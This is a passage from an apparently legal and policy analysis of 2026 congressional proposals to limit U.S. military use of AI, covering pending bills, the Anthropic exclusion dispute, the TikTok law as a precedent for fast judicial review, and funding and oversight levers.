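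A narrower provision would let the developer refuse to supply new versions or accept new users after 30 days' notice, but never switch off a model already in operation. Soldiers would not lose a tool mid-mission, and the Department would still have a reason to keep its promises. The provision would not stop forbidden uses that the existing model could handle.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

The defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 was the main chance to put limits into law. Several senators wrote separate bills that contributed to it.

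| Measure | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Ban three uses of AI, with a waiver for autonomous weapons | Introduced March 17; the Senate defense bill has similar bans |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Require audits and reports for "high-consequence" uses | Introduced June 2 |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Require human judgment and records of targeting decisions | Introduced June 4; partly in the Senate defense bill |
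| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | Name an accountable commander for each engagement or type of engagement | Introduced June 8 |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Require certification and testing | Introduced June 8; the main basis of the Senate text |
| Senate defense bill, sections 1647 and 1653 | Ban three uses; require human control, testing and an incident database | Blocked on the floor July 14 |
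| House defense bill, sections 1502 and 1524 | Require incident reports and a new version of Directive 3000.09 | Passed July 22 |

A few words in the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) greatly affect what it would restrict. The bill would forbid the Department to use AI to track people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. That covers data the government buys, and it does not require proof of intent. The bill also refers to Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date, so the Department could not loosen the rule by rewriting the directive. Liang found the Senate committee's surveillance language less specific than that of the other Democratic proposals.

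The weapons ban in the same bill is vaguer because it borrows the directive's undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a critic described to Responsible Statecraft as a loophole. The waiver is more precise. The secretary would have to certify that the weapon makes errors no more often than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions, which gives a judge something to check. The Senate defense bill drops this waiver. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Senate bill does not mention the directive's existing waiver, so it is unclear whether that one would survive.

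Slotkin's bill gives nobody a right to sue and sets no deadline for a court. Just Security's comparison of the main bills describes testing, training, audit logs and reports to Congress, but no private lawsuits. A later bipartisan bill would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These safeguards could prevent many mistakes, but they would help less if the Department deliberately ignored them.

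Even these limits were not law by mid-November. The Senate bill had fallen short of the 60 votes it needed for debate, in a 50 to 46 vote, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Lee reported that House leaders had arranged to attach a voter identification bill to their version, and that Trump had said he would sign nothing else until that measure reached him. On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove a provision on weapons technology cooperation with Israel, according to Ioanes's *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (2026). Negotiators usually finish a compromise in time for votes in December or January.

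### Provisions for a statute

A statute that creates a right to sue should name the plaintiffs, the court and the remedies, and expressly allow suits against the United States. Al-Haramain lost its surveillance award because FISA did not allow such a suit clearly enough. A fixed minimum payment for each victim would also keep a case from becoming moot when the program ended. Congress cannot create an injury where none exists, so the best plaintiffs are people whom a violation affects directly, such as those whose information is in the files, a soldier ordered to operate the weapon, or a company that lost a contract to a noncompliant rival. People in the files would need to know about the files to sue, so the statute should require the Department to notify them after a set period. These provisions would lead to more litigation over secret programs, including some weak cases.

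Notice before exclusion would have let Anthropic correct Michael's memorandum before Hegseth signed anything. Congress could let the Department freeze new purchases for three weeks while the supplier replied. Notice would also warn a hostile supplier, so the statute would need an emergency exception, but the secretary should have to explain the emergency in writing. The statute should also provide that a later hearing does not make up for the lack of an earlier one. Otherwise, officials could skip the notice at little risk under the D.C. Circuit's finding of harmless error.

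A deadline for judgment needs a consequence if the court misses it. Under a 1996 law on prison lawsuits, if a prison asks a judge to end an order about its conditions and the judge does not rule within 30 days, or 90 with an extension, the order is automatically suspended until the judge rules. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Miller v. French* (2000), but left open whether a shorter period might deny due process. A supply chain law could similarly suspend an exclusion if the court has not ruled within 120 days. The government would object that a slow judge could put a dangerous supplier back on its networks, so the suspension should not force the Department to buy or install anything.

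A short deadline can also hurt the plaintiff. Some of Judge Lin's best evidence appeared during the five months between her two rulings, as the government changed its account of the danger. A judge who had to decide in 30 days might have trusted the government's first account.

An automatic stay would delay a new system while a court considered a challenge, much as a GAO protest delays a contract. Plaintiffs would not have to win the weighing of harms, as Anthropic failed to do in April. But the stay would also delay some systems that soldiers need and tempt competitors to sue just to cause delay. Congress could limit it to one period of 60 days before a weapon is first fielded, and let the secretary override it by certifying a specific need to the court. The stay would not stop a secret deployment, because nobody would know to file a challenge.

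Lawyers with security clearances could answer the government's classified evidence without showing it to their clients. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay work this way, though they often cannot discuss the evidence with their clients. After *Fazaga*, a statute would have to say clearly that this procedure replaces the state secrets privilege. The executive grants clearances and can revoke them, as it did with Mark Zaid's, so the court should have to approve any revocation during a case.

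Reports to Congress impose little burden and can reveal a program that nobody outside the government would otherwise discover. The Department must already report waivers of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and Slotkin's bill would set a five-day deadline for the waiver it creates. Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in current law, which requires the Department to estimate how long a waiver will last but doesn't require it to tell Congress if the waiver lasts longer. Gillibrand's bill would let the Department delay some notices when disclosure could endanger national security, which might postpone the most important ones.

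An inspector general can read classified files and interview staff, but can be fired by the president. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. That September a federal judge ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give the notice and fire them again a month later. A statute that relies on an inspector general should also require the same reports to go directly to Congress.

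### TikTok as a test of fast review

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the app's American business, after which app stores and hosting companies would have to drop it. The law required challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. TikTok filed its petition on May 7, and the court upheld the law on December 6, the date by which both sides had asked for a ruling. The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025 and upheld the law unanimously on January 17, two days before the ban was due to begin.

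The D.C. Circuit spent 213 days on TikTok's case, slightly longer than the 200 it later spent on Anthropic's petition. But TikTok was better protected, because the ban did not start until the courts had finished, whereas Anthropic's designation took effect immediately. That delay helped TikTok more than a faster ruling would have. The government offered classified evidence, but this did not slow the case much because the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both ruled on the public record.

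The government then did not enforce the law. TikTok went offline for a few hours on the weekend of January 18. On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to act for 75 days, and he kept extending the pause. The attorney general assured Apple and Google that they would face no penalties, and they put the app back in their stores in February. A joint venture with American investors took over TikTok's U.S. business in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

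In *What TikTok and Huawei Can Teach Anthropic*, Thorbecke (2026) argued in March that Washington's campaigns against technology companies usually attract a lot of publicity but do "remarkably little lasting damage". That was true of TikTok partly because the president decided to spare it. He did not spare Anthropic, and the Department spent the next six months removing Claude.

The TikTok law gave only the attorney general the power to seek penalties. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts seldom review a decision not to enforce a law, so nobody else could easily make the government act. A limit on military AI enforced the same way would be weaker still, because the attorney general would have to act against another department of the same administration.

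The Supreme Court had also only upheld a law, without ordering anyone to act, and the executive ignored it. A plaintiff who wins an injunction is in a stronger position because a judge can demand progress reports and hold officials in contempt. Even then, the judge relies on the executive to carry out the order.

### Objections to detailed limits and fast review

The military objects that lawsuits take officers away from their work. A case on a 60-day schedule needs sworn statements from the people who understand the system, and in wartime those people are busy fighting. This is a strong argument against reviewing individual strikes, but a much weaker one against reviewing decisions to field a new weapon or exclude a supplier, which the Department usually prepares for weeks or months.

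Detailed rules also age quickly. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device itself. That could stop being true if drones had a reliable enough connection to a data center. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, to force Congress to update it. But the limit would disappear if Congress did nothing, which is a serious risk in a year when the defense bill itself stalled. It would be safer to keep the limit permanent and let only the technical details expire.

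Vague rules can cause delay. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress told the Department to develop a way of assessing AI models but let it set the standards. The framework is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. By then the Department will probably have replaced many of the models it uses today.

### Money and oversight

Congress can enforce a limit without a plaintiff. In 1973 Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers sued to stop the bombing of Cambodia. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled for them on July 25, but an appeals court suspended the order within days. Justice Douglas then tried to stop the bombing, but the Supreme Court allowed it to continue for the time being. The appeals court later dismissed the case as a political question. The bombing ended on August 15 because Congress had cut off funding from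 that date.

Representative Valerie Foushee proposed a similar mechanism for AI in an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). It would have barred spending on AI surveillance that requires a warrant and required the Department to certify its compliance every year. The annual spending bill was another opportunity, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

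Cutting off money works best against large, visible operations. A bombing campaign needs fuel and aircraft, while a forbidden search on a model the Department already pays for costs almost nothing. Officials can also ignore the restriction and spend the money. In 2014 the Obama administration traded five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. GAO found that the Defense Department had illegally spent nearly $1 million on the transfer, and nobody faced charges.

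Hearings and letters are quicker than a spending fight, but they depend on members of Congress staying interested. The fiscal 2026 act required the Department to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, although Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing in March. Congress could get a faster answer by withholding part of an office's budget until the report arrives. For surveillance, it could stop paying for the whole program if the Department failed to produce the logs, so nobody would have to trace the cost of a single search.
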